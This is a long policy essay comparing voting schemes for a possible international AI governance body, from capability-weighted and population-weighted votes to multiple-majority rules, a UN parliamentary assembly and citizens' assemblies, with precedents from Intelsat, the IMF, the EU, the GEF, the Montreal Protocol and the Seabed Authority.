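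The nine founders together have 67% of the equity, only just above two-thirds. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly all its founding partners or a good number of outsiders for any major decision. But shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. Only the requirement that the founders separately agree would then restrain it. That requirement appears in the proposal's summary, but the draft treaty at the end requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission looks accidental, and anyone who used the draft would need to correct it.

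The plan leaves most of the world with very little say. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment, so countries in good standing would probably not get one through their free shares. The plan excludes Taiwan from the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, and excludes China because the United States would presumably object. Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to prevent one country from making all the decisions.

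Some of the proposed safeguards do not depend on votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding state could shut down the data centres, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the models. If these safeguards worked, they would protect the smaller founders better than the voting rule would, because a government that had seized the project could ignore a vote. But they may not work, and Forethought proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible.

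The case for American participation is also weaker than it was for Intelsat in one respect. In 1964, all parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States traded later influence for speed and early control. If American leaders expect their lead in AI to grow, they have less reason to make that trade. But the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for AI chips, whereas it needed no foreign technology for satellites.

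### Weights that go stale and rewards for building

China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it has only about 6% of the IMF's votes. The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, and the current formula dates from 2008. Boston University (2025) points out that a new formula needs 85% of the votes, which lets the United States and Europe block it. In April 2026, the IMF (2026) endorsed principles calling for any reform to be gradual and to avoid excessive change in a single review. Members had still not finished approving the previous round of quota increases.

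AI capability can change much faster than national output. If China's computing power tripled every year while everyone else's doubled, after three years the American share would have fallen from 75% to 55% and the Chinese share would have risen from 15% to 37%, enough to block a two-thirds decision. If vote shares were reviewed every five years, China could spend several years with far fewer votes than its capability justified.

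Automatic updates would solve this problem but make another one worse. States would gain votes by building more computing power, even when the body's purpose is to slow such building down, and would lose votes if they shut down machines to comply with a limit. If other countries' computing power stayed the same, China would have to nearly triple its own to gain a veto under a two-thirds rule. Under an 85% rule, a single new data centre might be enough.

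Fixing the weights at a past date could avoid rewarding new construction, but the weights would become outdated again. A more promising option is to count only computing power that inspectors have verified, and to keep counting chips that a state has switched off under the treaty. States would then have a reason to reveal hidden or smuggled chips. A cap would also help, because a state that had reached it would gain no votes by building more.

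### Companies hold most of the capability

Because private companies own most AI chips, a company's investment could increase its government's voting weight even if the company opposed the government's position. The company could also shift voting weight to another country by moving machines there, without any public decision in either country.

Intelsat gave private companies a direct role. A state could designate a telecommunications company to sign the operating agreement, and the governors on the board represented these signatories. The American signatory was COMSAT, a private company set up by law. The President appointed only three of its fifteen directors, while telecommunications carriers chose six and the public shareholders six. A similar scheme for AI might let Google or Microsoft hold part of the American vote. This would include the people who control the machines but make it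 even harder to say whom the vote represented.

Tanner and colleagues describe how heads of AI companies discussed regulation with national leaders over lunch at the G7 summit in June 2026. Companies can thus have access to leaders without having votes, as they would under Forethought's plan. This seems better for binding limits, since companies with votes would be voting on their own regulation.

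### Do outvoted states comply?

Weighted votes help persuade powerful states to join, but Forethought's review of voting rules lists lower compliance as one of their weaknesses. The review draws on work by the political scientists Blake and Payton. It presents this weakness as a theoretical prediction and gives no measured difference in compliance between organisations with weighted and equal votes. The reasoning is plausible, because a government that never had a chance of winning has little reason to feel bound by the result.

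Some older evidence favors weighted voting. The legal scholar Stephen Zamora observed in 1980 that the most efficient international economic agencies used weighted votes and operated with the most consensus. But he attributed this partly to their narrow functions, objective criteria and competent staff. An AI body would face much broader questions, and experts do not yet agree on objective criteria for a safe model.

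States that think their voting weight is unfair can also create rival institutions. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's dissatisfaction with its voting share was widely seen as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A rival bank may do little harm and may even give borrowers more choice, but a rival AI body with looser limits could defeat the purpose of the first one.

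### Capability weighting under the six tests

If votes strictly follow computing power, states with no AI data centres have no votes, so the scheme fails on inclusion. Basic votes would give every member some voting power.

Weighting votes this way does very poorly on equal standing. If the United States had 75% of the votes and China 15%, each American would count for about 20 times as much as each Chinese person and 140 times as much as the average person elsewhere. Giving every state one vote creates a larger per-person gap between Tuvalu and India, but Tuvalu cannot decide anything alone.

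Most of the votes would belong to a government that its own voters can remove, which would not be the case if votes were weighted by population. But those voters are 4.2% of humanity, and no one else would have authorised the government making the decisions.

Contributions reflect members' stakes fairly well when members are deciding how to spend money they have paid in, but computing power is a poor measure of stakes when a decision concerns a danger to everyone. By the earlier calculation, giving the United States 75% of the votes would be fair only if the average American had about 68 times as much at stake as the average person elsewhere.

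Without a cap on any one state's voting weight, outvoted states have no protection inside the body. The United States could award itself all the income from a shared AI fund, and the others could only leave. A cap, with the excess weight shared equally, gives them real protection, especially when combined with a two-thirds rule.

The scheme's main strength is that the governments with the most votes could carry out what they agreed. A decision that the United States and China both supported would cover about 90% of the known AI computing power. The scheme is much less useful for a decision that either country opposes, and a high voting threshold or a low cap on votes cannot make an unwilling government send inspectors into its data centres.

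## Requiring several majorities at once

Equal votes protect small states, population weights come closest to treating people equally, and capability weights give the leading AI states a reason to take part. A scheme can combine these principles by averaging the three weights into one for each state's vote, or by counting the votes separately under each principle and requiring a majority in every count.

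A body of five states shows the difference. State A has 60% of the people, and B, C, D and E have 10% each. Averaging each state's share of the people with an equal share of 20% gives A 40% of the votes and the others 15% each. Under a simple majority, A and B can outvote the other three by 55 to 45, and the four small states can outvote A by 60 to 40. Suppose instead that a decision needs both most of the states and most of the people. A then has a veto, because the other states have only 40% of the people. Any three small states also have a veto, because A needs two of the four to reach a majority of states. Averaging gives no veto to A or to three small states, because a coalition with too few states can make up for it with more people, and vice versa.

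Counting votes in separate ways is older than international organisations. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) found the method in the writings of a community leader in seventeenth-century Moravia and recommends it for bodies whose members differ greatly in size. One count is the number of members in favour, and the other is the sum of their weights, which would most likely reflect what each member pays.

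### Averaging the principles into one vote

The American geographer Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposed that each state in the General Assembly should cast a vote with the weight

W = (P + C + M) / 3

Here P is the state's percentage of the members' combined population, and C is its percentage of what members have paid into the regular UN budget, for example over the previous three years. M is an equal share for every member, currently 1/193, or 0.518%. For the United States, the current figures give (4.2 + 22.0 + 0.5) / 3, or 8.9%.

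The table repeats this for three other states and compares the results with Schwartzberg's. The last column is a new calculation that replaces C with compute share. The populations come from Worldometer, and the contributions from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2027.

| | Share of UN budget | Weight in the 2004 plan | Weight now | Weight with compute share |
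|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 26.6% |
| China | 20.0% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| India | 1.1% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 6.1–7.8% |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

Schwartzberg included contributions because he thought wealthy countries would otherwise have too little reason to accept reform. In 2004 those were mostly the United States, Japan and Western European countries. China's share of the budget has since risen from 1.5% to 20.0%, so a formula meant to reassure the United States would now give more votes to China, its main rival.

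The formula counts only contributions that states have paid. If the United States paid nothing for the whole period, its weight would fall to 1.6% and China's would rise to 14.4%. Schwartzberg intended this as an incentive to pay. A later version by Dahl and Groff instead uses the size of each state's economy, which a government cannot withhold.

With UN contributions in the formula, the United States, China and India together have 27.9% of the votes, too few to block a two-thirds decision. With compute share instead, the United States can block one together with either China or the EU's 27 members, who have about 8% of the votes in total. The United States and India have 32.7% before counting India's computing power. To block a decision alone, they would need India to have at least slightly under 2% of the world's computing power, and nobody has a reliable figure for India's share.

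No state could block a decision alone, but the United States could do so with allies holding more than 6.7% of the votes. The 129 smallest of the 193 members would together have at most 29% of the votes, so they would lose the veto they have when each member has one vote.

Most states would lose voting share under Schwartzberg's original formula. He calculated that the combined share of 158 of the 191 members at the time would fall from 83% to 38%. He argued that they should accept this because 38% of the votes in an Assembly with real powers is worth more than 83% in one without them. This argument is less persuasive for a small state that fears being outvoted, since an Assembly without powers cannot impose anything on it.

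Schwartzberg wanted binding decisions to require two-thirds of the weighted votes and the support of members with a majority of the voting members' total population. His revised plan, published by WFM Canada (2017), required two-thirds of the member states as well as half of the world's people. This restored the small-state veto that he had criticised in 2004. By then he assumed that governments would not amend the UN Charter, and he thought the Assembly could declare some resolutions binding without an amendment. That is hard to reconcile with the Charter's limits on the Assembly's powers.

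### The Binding Triad

Richard Hudson, a journalist who had covered the UN for twenty years, proposed a stricter combination called the Binding Triad. A General Assembly resolution would bind every member if the states supporting it made up two-thirds of the membership, two-thirds of the members' population and two-thirds of contributions to the UN. Hudson's *Binding Triad* presents the scheme as a way to make disarmament possible. *Binding Triad, Anyone?* (Silva, 1990) explains that the UN could not decide a country's internal affairs or have its own armed forces, and that the World Court would settle doubtful cases. If the scheme were applied to AI, the Court would soon have to decide whether training a model in Texas is an internal affair when the model could harm people elsewhere.

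The 65 smallest states could block a resolution by number, as they can under the Assembly's present two-thirds rule. India and China together could block it by population, and the United States could block it by contributions with either China or both Japan and Germany. Schwartzberg rejected the Triad mainly because of the small states' veto. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes a milder version with three simple majorities, which would raise the number of states needed to block a resolution to 97.

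No single country has a veto in either version. In 2018, the Assembly voted 189 to 2 for a resolution against the American embargo on Cuba, with the United States and Israel opposed. The supporters had about 96% of the members' population and 78% of the assessed contributions, so under the Triad the resolution would have bound the United States. The United States has kept the embargo through decades of such votes, so it would be unlikely to agree to be bound this way. Replacing contributions with compute share would give a veto to the United States but not to China.

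Hudson tested the scheme in three weekend sessions with diplomats from UN missions. Such sessions can show whether the procedure is workable, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would obey the results.

### Bodies that already count more than once

Several international bodies already require more than one majority. The table gives the rules in their treaties or founding documents.

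| Body | What a decision needs | Formal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU | 55% of states, with 65% of the EU's people | Common, though most laws pass with no state against |
| Global Environment Facility (GEF) | 60% of participating states and 60% of contributions | Rare, if any |
| Council of the International Seabed Authority | Two-thirds of those voting, and no majority against in any of four chambers | Rare |
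| Montreal Protocol, for adjustments | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | None so far |

The EU's rule removed the need for negotiated voting weights, which governments had previously had to renegotiate whenever new members joined. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 29 votes and Poland 27, although Germany had more than twice as many people. The present rule also requires at least four states to block a law. Otherwise Germany, France and Italy, which have about 47% of the EU's population, could block one by themselves.

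That safeguard mattered for AI in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act. They needed at least one more government to block the law. Negotiators agreed on lighter obligations for most such models and stricter ones for the most powerful, and all 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024. But the EU still requires unanimity on tax and most foreign policy, and governments might see a limit on AI as closer to those subjects than to ordinary market rules.

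The GEF, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, began in 1991 as a pilot run mainly by the World Bank. Donors wanted votes to be proportional to contributions, while developing countries wanted each country to have an equal vote. The 1994 compromise counts votes both ways, so each side can block the other. GEF Council members who represent several countries may also cast each country's vote separately, which World Bank directors cannot do. A global AI fund would face almost the same dispute, and the GEF looks like the best existing model for one. Forethought describes an alternative at the World Bank's investment-guarantee agency, which adjusts votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals.

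The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the closest parallel to an AI limit because it restricts production. Its 1987 text let two-thirds of the parties tighten existing limits if they accounted for at least half of the consumption of the controlled substances. This resembled a vote weighted by computing power, since the heaviest users had the most influence. A 1990 amendment, agreed as the parties tried to bring in more developing countries, replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. Adjustments to existing limits bind all parties without new ratifications, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which each state can decline to ratify.

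The parties have made every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule still matters, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise beforehand, but nobody knows whether an outvoted country would comply. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes for many of the banned substances, whereas a developer told to stop training a larger model may have no substitute to sell.

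### What the Seabed Authority conceded to the United States

The Seabed Authority's chambers come from an attempt to persuade the United States to join. President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules on deep-sea mining. In 1994, governments agreed to drop compulsory transfers of mining technology and limits on production. They also divided the Authority's 36-member Council into chambers, including ones for large consumers of minerals, large investors in mining and major exporters.

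The agreement guarantees the United States a seat in the consumers' chamber if it joins. That chamber has four members, and three of them can block a substantive decision, so the United States would need two allies to block one. The United States would have more power over money. The five largest contributors have seats on the Finance Committee until the Authority can pay its own administrative costs. The committee decides substantive questions by consensus, and financial decisions must be based on its recommendations.

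The sequence of events casts doubt on Forethought's suggestion that the United States stayed out of the Authority because it was refused weighted votes. The Clinton administration signed the revised agreement in 1994 and sent it to the Senate along with the Convention. The Senate's foreign relations committee backed the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, and by 2012, 34 of the 100 had announced their opposition. They objected to paying royalties to an international body and to losing some American freedom of action.

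The 1994 concessions therefore satisfied the president but not enough senators. An AI treaty could fail in the same way even if its voting rule gave the American government everything it asked for. The United States also had a way to mine without joining. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction.

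### A rule for changing a limit on training

Suppose a treaty requires outside inspectors to approve any training run above a set amount of computing power. Members can later change that amount, as they can adjust limits under the Montreal Protocol. A change binds everyone if it has the support of:

- more than half of the member states;
- states with more than half of the members' population; and
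- every state that hosts at least 10% of the world's known AI computing power.

Only the United States and China currently meet the 10% condition. A fixed 10% threshold suits the available data better than an IMF-style blocking share of just over 15%, because China's estimated share of 15% is too close to that figure. It also treats the two rivals alike, whereas a rule requiring a majority of computing power would give a veto to the United States but not to China, which would then have little reason to join.

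If all 193 UN members joined, the United States alone, China alone, any 97 states, or governments representing half of the population could block a change. If every state decided by coin toss, about one proposal in eight would pass, compared with one in two under a single simple majority. In practice, negotiation before the vote would make agreement more likely, while rivalry between the United States and China would make it less likely.

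The rule would work reasonably well if both countries feared the same thing, such as models that help terrorists make pathogens. Each could accept a lower threshold knowing that it also bound the other. The rule would fail if either country thought it was about to gain a decisive lead. Smaller states could also cause deadlock by withholding votes until they were promised access to chips. This bargaining might get them a fairer share of the benefits, but it could delay an urgent decision by months.

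*Voting Rules in International Organizations* suggests that quadratic voting could in theory reconcile efficient decisions with protecting members' interests. Members buy votes on each issue, and the cost rises with the square of the number bought, so a state can show that it cares strongly without having a veto. But a state that lost such a vote on AI could still refuse to comply.

### Who gains from deadlock

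AI development continues when a vote fails, even though negotiators often describe a veto as a way to prevent change. If members cannot agree on a limit, companies can keep training larger models. The leading developers and their host governments gain from the delay, while people everywhere bear the risk. Even an existing threshold becomes less strict over time if members cannot update it, because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing power.

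The effect reverses if the treaty forbids large training runs until members vote to allow them. Under the Binding Triad, 65 states with 0.9% of humanity could then keep the ban in place indefinitely. That could also do serious harm, for instance by delaying medical research that depends on better models. What happens without a decision may therefore matter more than the exact majorities required.

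Under the Seabed Authority's agreement, once the expert commission recommends approving a company's plan of work, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council doesn't decide within the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Requiring a majority in every chamber therefore makes it hard to stop a recommended project, as well as to adopt new rules.

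An AI treaty could make a temporary pause the default. If inspectors reported that a model had crossed a danger level defined in the treaty, training would stop for 90 days. Members could lift the pause early, or extend it, only by winning all three counts. If they deadlocked, training would resume after the 90 days. This would give the inspectors a good deal of power, and a mistaken report could make a company lose its lead. But the loss would be limited, so the United States and China might accept this pause more readily than a permanent limit they could not veto.

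### Several majorities under the six tests

Every member state has a vote under either method, and the averaged formula gives even Tuvalu 0.17% of the vote. Neither method solves the problem of Taiwan unless the founders change the membership rules.

Averaging improves equal standing compared with one vote per state, but a large gap remains. With Schwartzberg's formula and current contributions, each Tuvaluan has about 4,000 times as much voting weight as each Indian, down from roughly 150,000 times under one vote per state. A separate population count prevents governments that represent a minority of people from passing anything, but they can still block what the majority wants.

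Any decision that needs the support of countries with most of the world's people must win over some autocracies, so its authorisation is weak. Schwartzberg calculated in 2004 that his formula would raise the share of votes held by countries rated "free" from 46% to 61%. Since then, China's weight has grown, and V-Dem now classifies India, which he counted as free, as an electoral autocracy.

Counting each group's votes separately can reflect stakes well if the groups fit the decision. Contributors and recipients are sensible groups for a fund. For limits on training, a veto for the United States and China reflects what their companies would lose, but it greatly overstates their stake in avoiding a catastrophe. The proposed rule would also need different groups for decisions about chip-making machines.

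The main strength of separate majorities is protection against being outvoted. No narrow coalition could take all the income from AI or shut down one country's industry. States that want action have much less protection, since a single large opponent can block a measure that most governments voted for and leave those states exposed to the danger it was meant to reduce.

A decision that passed under the proposed rule would be likely to take effect, because the United States and China would both have agreed to it. A decision reached by averaging would be less likely to take effect, because the other members could outvote the United States even if the formula included compute share.

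## A UN parliamentary assembly

Every scheme so far gives the vote to governments. One delegation casts a state's entire vote, whatever its weight, even for citizens who disagree. A UN parliamentary assembly would instead have several hundred members with one vote each, drawn from national parliaments or directly elected. Two Indian members could then vote on opposite sides of an AI treaty, whereas India's delegation in the General Assembly cannot split its vote.

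Most advocates want to start with an advisory assembly of national parliamentarians and eventually turn it into a world parliament, whose members the public would elect and whose laws would bind everyone. Brauer and Bummel (2020), in *A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*, describe the advisory assembly as "a modest start". The General Assembly could create it without amending the UN Charter. Arguments for the advisory assembly often do not apply to a world parliament, which is a far larger proposal.

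### Who has proposed it

The founders of the League of Nations considered a people's assembly but did not create one. The modern proposal owes much to a booklet by the Canadian world federalist Dieter Heinrich, which the World Federalist Movement published in 1992. Heinrich later wrote a history of the idea, in *Case for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*, where he compares its slow progress to a fire in a coal seam. He thought an assembly could strengthen democracy inside countries and symbolise the world as one community.

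Writing after the street protests against globalisation in Seattle and Prague, Falk and Strauss (2001), in *Bridging the Globalization Gap*, attributed part of the anger to citizens' lack of a say in global institutions. They also argued, more boldly, that an elected assembly might gradually weaken a system in which armed states settle disputes by war. Its members would represent people instead of states, so they could form coalitions around shared opinions, and those coalitions could compromise with each other. Falk and Strauss (2024) still defend the idea, and their reasons now include climate change and pandemics.

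An international campaign for an assembly began in 2007, led by the organisation now called Democracy Without Borders. The European Parliament had endorsed an assembly in 2005, and did so again in 2018. It wanted the assembly to have "genuine rights of information, participation and control". According to *A World Parliamentary Assembly*, 1,540 parliamentarians from 123 countries had joined the campaign by 2018. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, puts the number of parliamentarians worldwide at 44,000, so at most 3.5% had joined.

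### How many seats each country gets

If seats strictly followed population, dozens of small states would get none. Advocates therefore favour degressive proportionality, under which more populous states get more seats but fewer per person. The European Parliament uses this principle. Germany has the maximum of 96 seats and Malta the minimum of 6, so a German member represents about nine times as many people as a Maltese one.

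A simple way to get this result is to give every state b seats plus one for every d people, so a state with population p has b + p/d seats. The number of people per seat, p/(b + p/d), then rises with p. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) reviews four methods, including the Cambridge Compromise, which works this way with b = 5 and a cap on the largest states' seats.

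Andreas Bummel, who directs Democracy Without Borders, published four models of a UN parliamentary assembly in 2009. The models have 675 to 809 seats, and every state gets at least two, so that both the majority and the minority in its parliament can send someone. Two models rely mainly on population, and the other two also count the share of the UN budget each state pays, according to the UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009). The UNPA Campaign's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives China 3–10% of the seats and India 2.8–9% in models of this kind. China's share would now be higher in the models that count contributions, because it pays far more of the UN budget than it did in 2009.

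The table shows why these ranges are so wide. It distributes 750 seats among the 193 UN members, using the 2026 populations from earlier sections. The calculations are new, and Bummel's formulas differ in detail.

| | Strict proportion | Two seats each, the rest by population | Two seats each, the rest by square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 134 | 67 | 19 |
| China | 128 | 64 | 18 |
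| United States | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| Tuvalu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two seats guaranteed to each state take up 386 of the 750, more than half. In the middle column, the 97 smallest states have just over a quarter of the seats but only 3.4% of the people. A Tuvaluan has about 4,500 times as much representation as an Indian in that column, and about 16,000 times as much in the last column. Both ratios are much lower than the General Assembly's 150,000, but representation is still far from equal.

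### Choosing the members

Bummel, in *Eine Parlamentarische Versammlung bei den Vereinten Nationen?*, compares three ways to choose members. Direct election would give members the clearest authorisation and let them work on UN business full-time, but he considers it too expensive and too novel for a first step. Parliaments could instead send some of their own members, as they do to several existing assemblies, but these members would already have a full-time job at home and might neglect their work in the assembly. Parliaments could also elect non-members, who would have more time but a weaker link to voters. Bummel recommends starting with national parliamentarians.

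That seems right for AI because a limit on training models takes effect only if national parliaments pass laws to enforce it, a point he does not make. National parliamentarians who had spent months examining the limit could argue for those laws at home, whereas directly elected members would have no vote in the national parliaments.

States without free elections pose a harder problem. The campaign would admit any UN member with a constitutional parliament, provided that its delegates came from that parliament, including the opposition, and not from the government. This condition would change little in China, where every legal party in the National People's Congress accepts the leadership of the Communist Party. Bummel replies that excluding such states would mean deciding which countries count as democracies, a judgement open to political abuse, and that contact with elected colleagues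 might have some democratic influence on delegates from these states.

His other reply was a calculation, based on Freedom House's ratings, that electoral democracies would hold between 56.9% and 67.1% of the seats, depending on the model. This is probably no longer true. Under V-Dem's current classification, autocracies would hold about 62% of the seats in the middle column of the table, or 53% if India counts as a democracy. The two organisations define democracy differently, so the change since 2009 is smaller than these figures suggest, but advocates can no longer assume a democratic majority.

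An assembly could also reject delegations that exclude the opposition, but it would need a standard for fair representation. In 2010, members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) challenged several delegations for failing to represent parties fairly, although PACE had never officially interpreted "fair representation".

### Party groups and powers

Members would sit with political allies from other countries instead of with their compatriots. This has worked in the European Parliament, where Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland found that party predicted members' recorded votes since 1979 better than nationality did. But European parties had similar histories and already cooperated. It is much less clear which group the governing parties of India, Egypt and Vietnam would belong in, and on AI, members might divide more by whether their countries have large data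 centres than by ideology.

The campaign suggests secret ballots to protect members whose autocratic governments might punish them for their votes. Secrecy would also prevent voters in democracies from checking how their own members voted, which weakens the main argument for having a parliament. A sensible compromise might be to vote secretly when electing officials and publicly on policy, though this would give less protection to the members who need it.

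At first, the assembly could debate anything on the General Assembly's agenda and send recommendations to the General Assembly. The campaign lists rights that governments might add later, such as questioning the Secretary-General, proposing changes to draft resolutions and sharing control of the UN budget. In the long run, the assembly and the General Assembly could become the two chambers of a world parliament. In an early estimate, Bummel put the cost at about €100 million a year.

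### The European and African precedents

The European Parliament began in the 1950s as an advisory assembly of national parliamentarians. In 1958 it had 142 members from six countries. It gained significant budgetary powers in 1970, when national parliaments still chose its members, and was first directly elected in 1979. Later treaties let it approve the European Commission and decide most laws jointly with governments. Advocates of a UN parliamentary assembly present this history as proof that a weak assembly can gain real power.

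Governments could share law-making with the European Parliament because the European Community already made binding law. The General Assembly has almost no law-making power to share. For a UN parliamentary assembly to follow the same path, governments would first have to give the UN powers that they have refused it since 1945. Turnout in European Parliament elections also fell as the Parliament's powers grew, from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014, and had recovered only to 51% by 2024.

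The Pan-African Parliament is probably a better guide to what would happen at the UN. It opened in 2004 with five members from each participating national parliament, whatever the country's size. Its powers were advisory, but its founders expected them to grow. In 2014 the African Union adopted a protocol that would give the parliament a limited role in proposing laws. The protocol needs 28 ratifications and had about half that number ten years later. In 2021 members physically fought over whether the presidency should rotate between regions. The parliament has survived and has given opposition politicians a continental platform, but most African governments have evidently seen no urgent reason to strengthen it.

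### What people say they want

In an experiment reported in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States which of several alternative versions of the UN they preferred. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations* explains that the versions differed in features such as how countries appoint delegates, how votes are distributed, whether anyone has a veto and how binding decisions are. The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised or lowered a design's appeal. They found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority, and for giving more control to bodies that represent citizens directly.

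The method makes it harder for respondents to approve of everything, since they must choose between designs. It still can't show whether they would accept a particular decision that went against them.

The largest survey on the subject took place in September 2025. The polling company Nira Data asked 117,071 people in 101 countries whether they were for or against creating a world parliament, elected by citizens, "to handle global issues". Weighted by population, 40% supported it, 27% opposed it and 33% chose neither, according to *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026) by Democracy Without Borders, which commissioned the survey. Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 countries.

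| | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| India | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| China | 37% | 36% | 28% |
| United States | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 25% | 41% | 34% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters in 16 countries, all of which Freedom House rates as free. Democracy Without Borders suggests that people with little power, at home or in the world, see a world parliament as a way to gain some, while citizens of democracies may fear the influence of autocracies. This explanation fits the finding that respondents with above-average incomes were the most hostile group. But unemployed people were much less supportive than full-time employees, which the explanation does not predict, and the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

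The sample has weaknesses too. Respondents answered online, and the pollsters weighted each country's results only by age and gender. More than half were in the highest education category, a far larger share than in the world's population. Since less educated people were more favourable, the survey may understate support. Also, 36% described themselves as members of an ethnic minority, which is high enough to raise doubts about how carefully people read the questions.

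The wording of the survey question matters more than any of this. Farrar (2026) objects in *Who wants a world Parliament?* that the question did not mention whether the parliament could overrule national governments. *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*, on EJIL: Talk!, reports on a different study that described a democratic world government in more detail and found much higher support, averaging 75% in countries that are not fully free. Respondents who like the idea may also feel no great need for it. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, which covered about 42,000 people in 17 countries, most respondents saw no major lack of democracy at the global level.

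Together, the surveys are good evidence that the public is not hostile to an elected world body, but they give little reason to think people would obey one. None of the questions described here mentioned AI.

### What it could do about AI

The campaign's published answers discuss climate change, human rights and fraud inside the UN, but contain no plan for AI. Parliamentarians have said more about AI through existing bodies. In October 2024 the IPU's assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI and democracy, which IPU (2026) describes as a mandate for parliaments to act on all aspects of AI governance. About 200 parliamentarians, staff and experts met in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 (BGIPU, the IPU's British group, published an account). Their declaration called for global red lines on AI so that technology companies would not decide alone. PACE warned in 2026 that regulation was not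 keeping up with AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI*.

These texts have the same limitation as the General Assembly's consensus resolutions. They record agreement that red lines are needed, but not where parliamentarians would draw them.

A standing assembly could add public scrutiny. Its committees could question UN officials about how they chose experts or why they dropped a proposal, and could invite, but not compel, AI developers to testify. It could also reveal disagreements within countries that national delegations hide. The committee vote of November 2026 recorded one American position on the Russian draft. Seventeen American members of an assembly would probably have split, and some might have proposed an amendment that members from Mexico or Zambia could support.

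The European Parliament was able to shape the EU's AI Act because the law could not pass without its consent. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position that put obligations on the developers of general-purpose models. Its negotiators insisted on binding rules despite resistance from France, Germany and Italy, and the final law contained a version of them. An advisory UN assembly could make the same demands, but governments would be free to ignore them.

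Some critics think the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) makes such an assembly unnecessary. It has 183 member parliaments and observer status at the General Assembly. Bummel answers that the IPU helps parliaments supervise their governments at home, while the new assembly would supervise the UN itself. The Socialist International has suggested converting the IPU into the assembly, but the campaign reports that the IPU has no interest in this role. For advice on AI, however, a permanent IPU committee with public hearings would be quicker and cheaper to set up than a new assembly. The IPU's most serious gap is that the US Congress is not a member.

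### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly would choose ordinary people at random instead of holding elections. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis tried this with 100 members. Its organisers first drew 100 places by lottery, with better odds for densely populated areas. Local organisations recruited candidates near each place, and a second lottery picked 100 of them so that the group resembled the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change. The members heard from experts and deliberated online, with interpreters, for 68 hours over about eleven weeks. They wrote a declaration for the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had promised to follow it.

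In a 100-member assembly, India and China would each have 17 or 18 members on average, and the United States 4. Before the draw, a Tuvaluan has the same chance of a place as an Indian, so people have almost perfectly equal standing. Autocracies also have less control over who takes part, though they could still block recruitment or intimidate the people chosen.

A group this small is unreliable when opinion is close. If 52% of humanity favoured a proposal, a purely random group of 100 would lack a majority for it nearly two times in five. At 60% support, this would happen about one time in 40. A group of 1,000 would be much more reliable, but harder to run as a single discussion.

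Larger exercises on AI have covered fewer countries. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed the subject in small groups and answered the same questions before and after. Their answers could show how opinions changed with information, but Meta, which had commissioned the forum, could decide what to do with the results.

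Members chosen by lot do not answer to voters, so they are poorly placed to impose a binding limit. They are better suited to giving advice, particularly on questions where politicians have fixed positions or depend on the industry for money. A parliamentary assembly could convene a citizens' assembly before a major vote on AI and be required to publish a reply to it. That would combine informed public opinion with members whom voters can remove, at least in democracies.

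### A parliamentary assembly under the six tests

Unlike any scheme based on governments' votes, the assembly would include political minorities. But the campaign would open it only to UN member states. Taiwan would again have no seat, although its people favoured a world parliament by 36% to 18% in the 2025 survey.

Degressive seat allocation represents people more equally than one vote per state, but less equally than strict population weighting. Even under the more proportional formula, India would have one member for every 22 million people. Members representing that many people could not keep in close touch with the public, however they were elected.

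Authorisation is the assembly's main strength in democracies, especially if members are directly elected. Countries where the government decides who can stand for parliament get no better authorisation than before, and they could now hold most of the seats.

Seats do not follow stakes. On a rule about exporting chip-making machines, the Netherlands would have about three members out of 750.

Outvoted countries need little protection from an advisory assembly. If the assembly made law, cross-border parties would make it less likely that the same countries lost every time, but the United States would have only 2% of the seats under the allocation in the middle column. A binding limit would therefore still need a second vote by governments.

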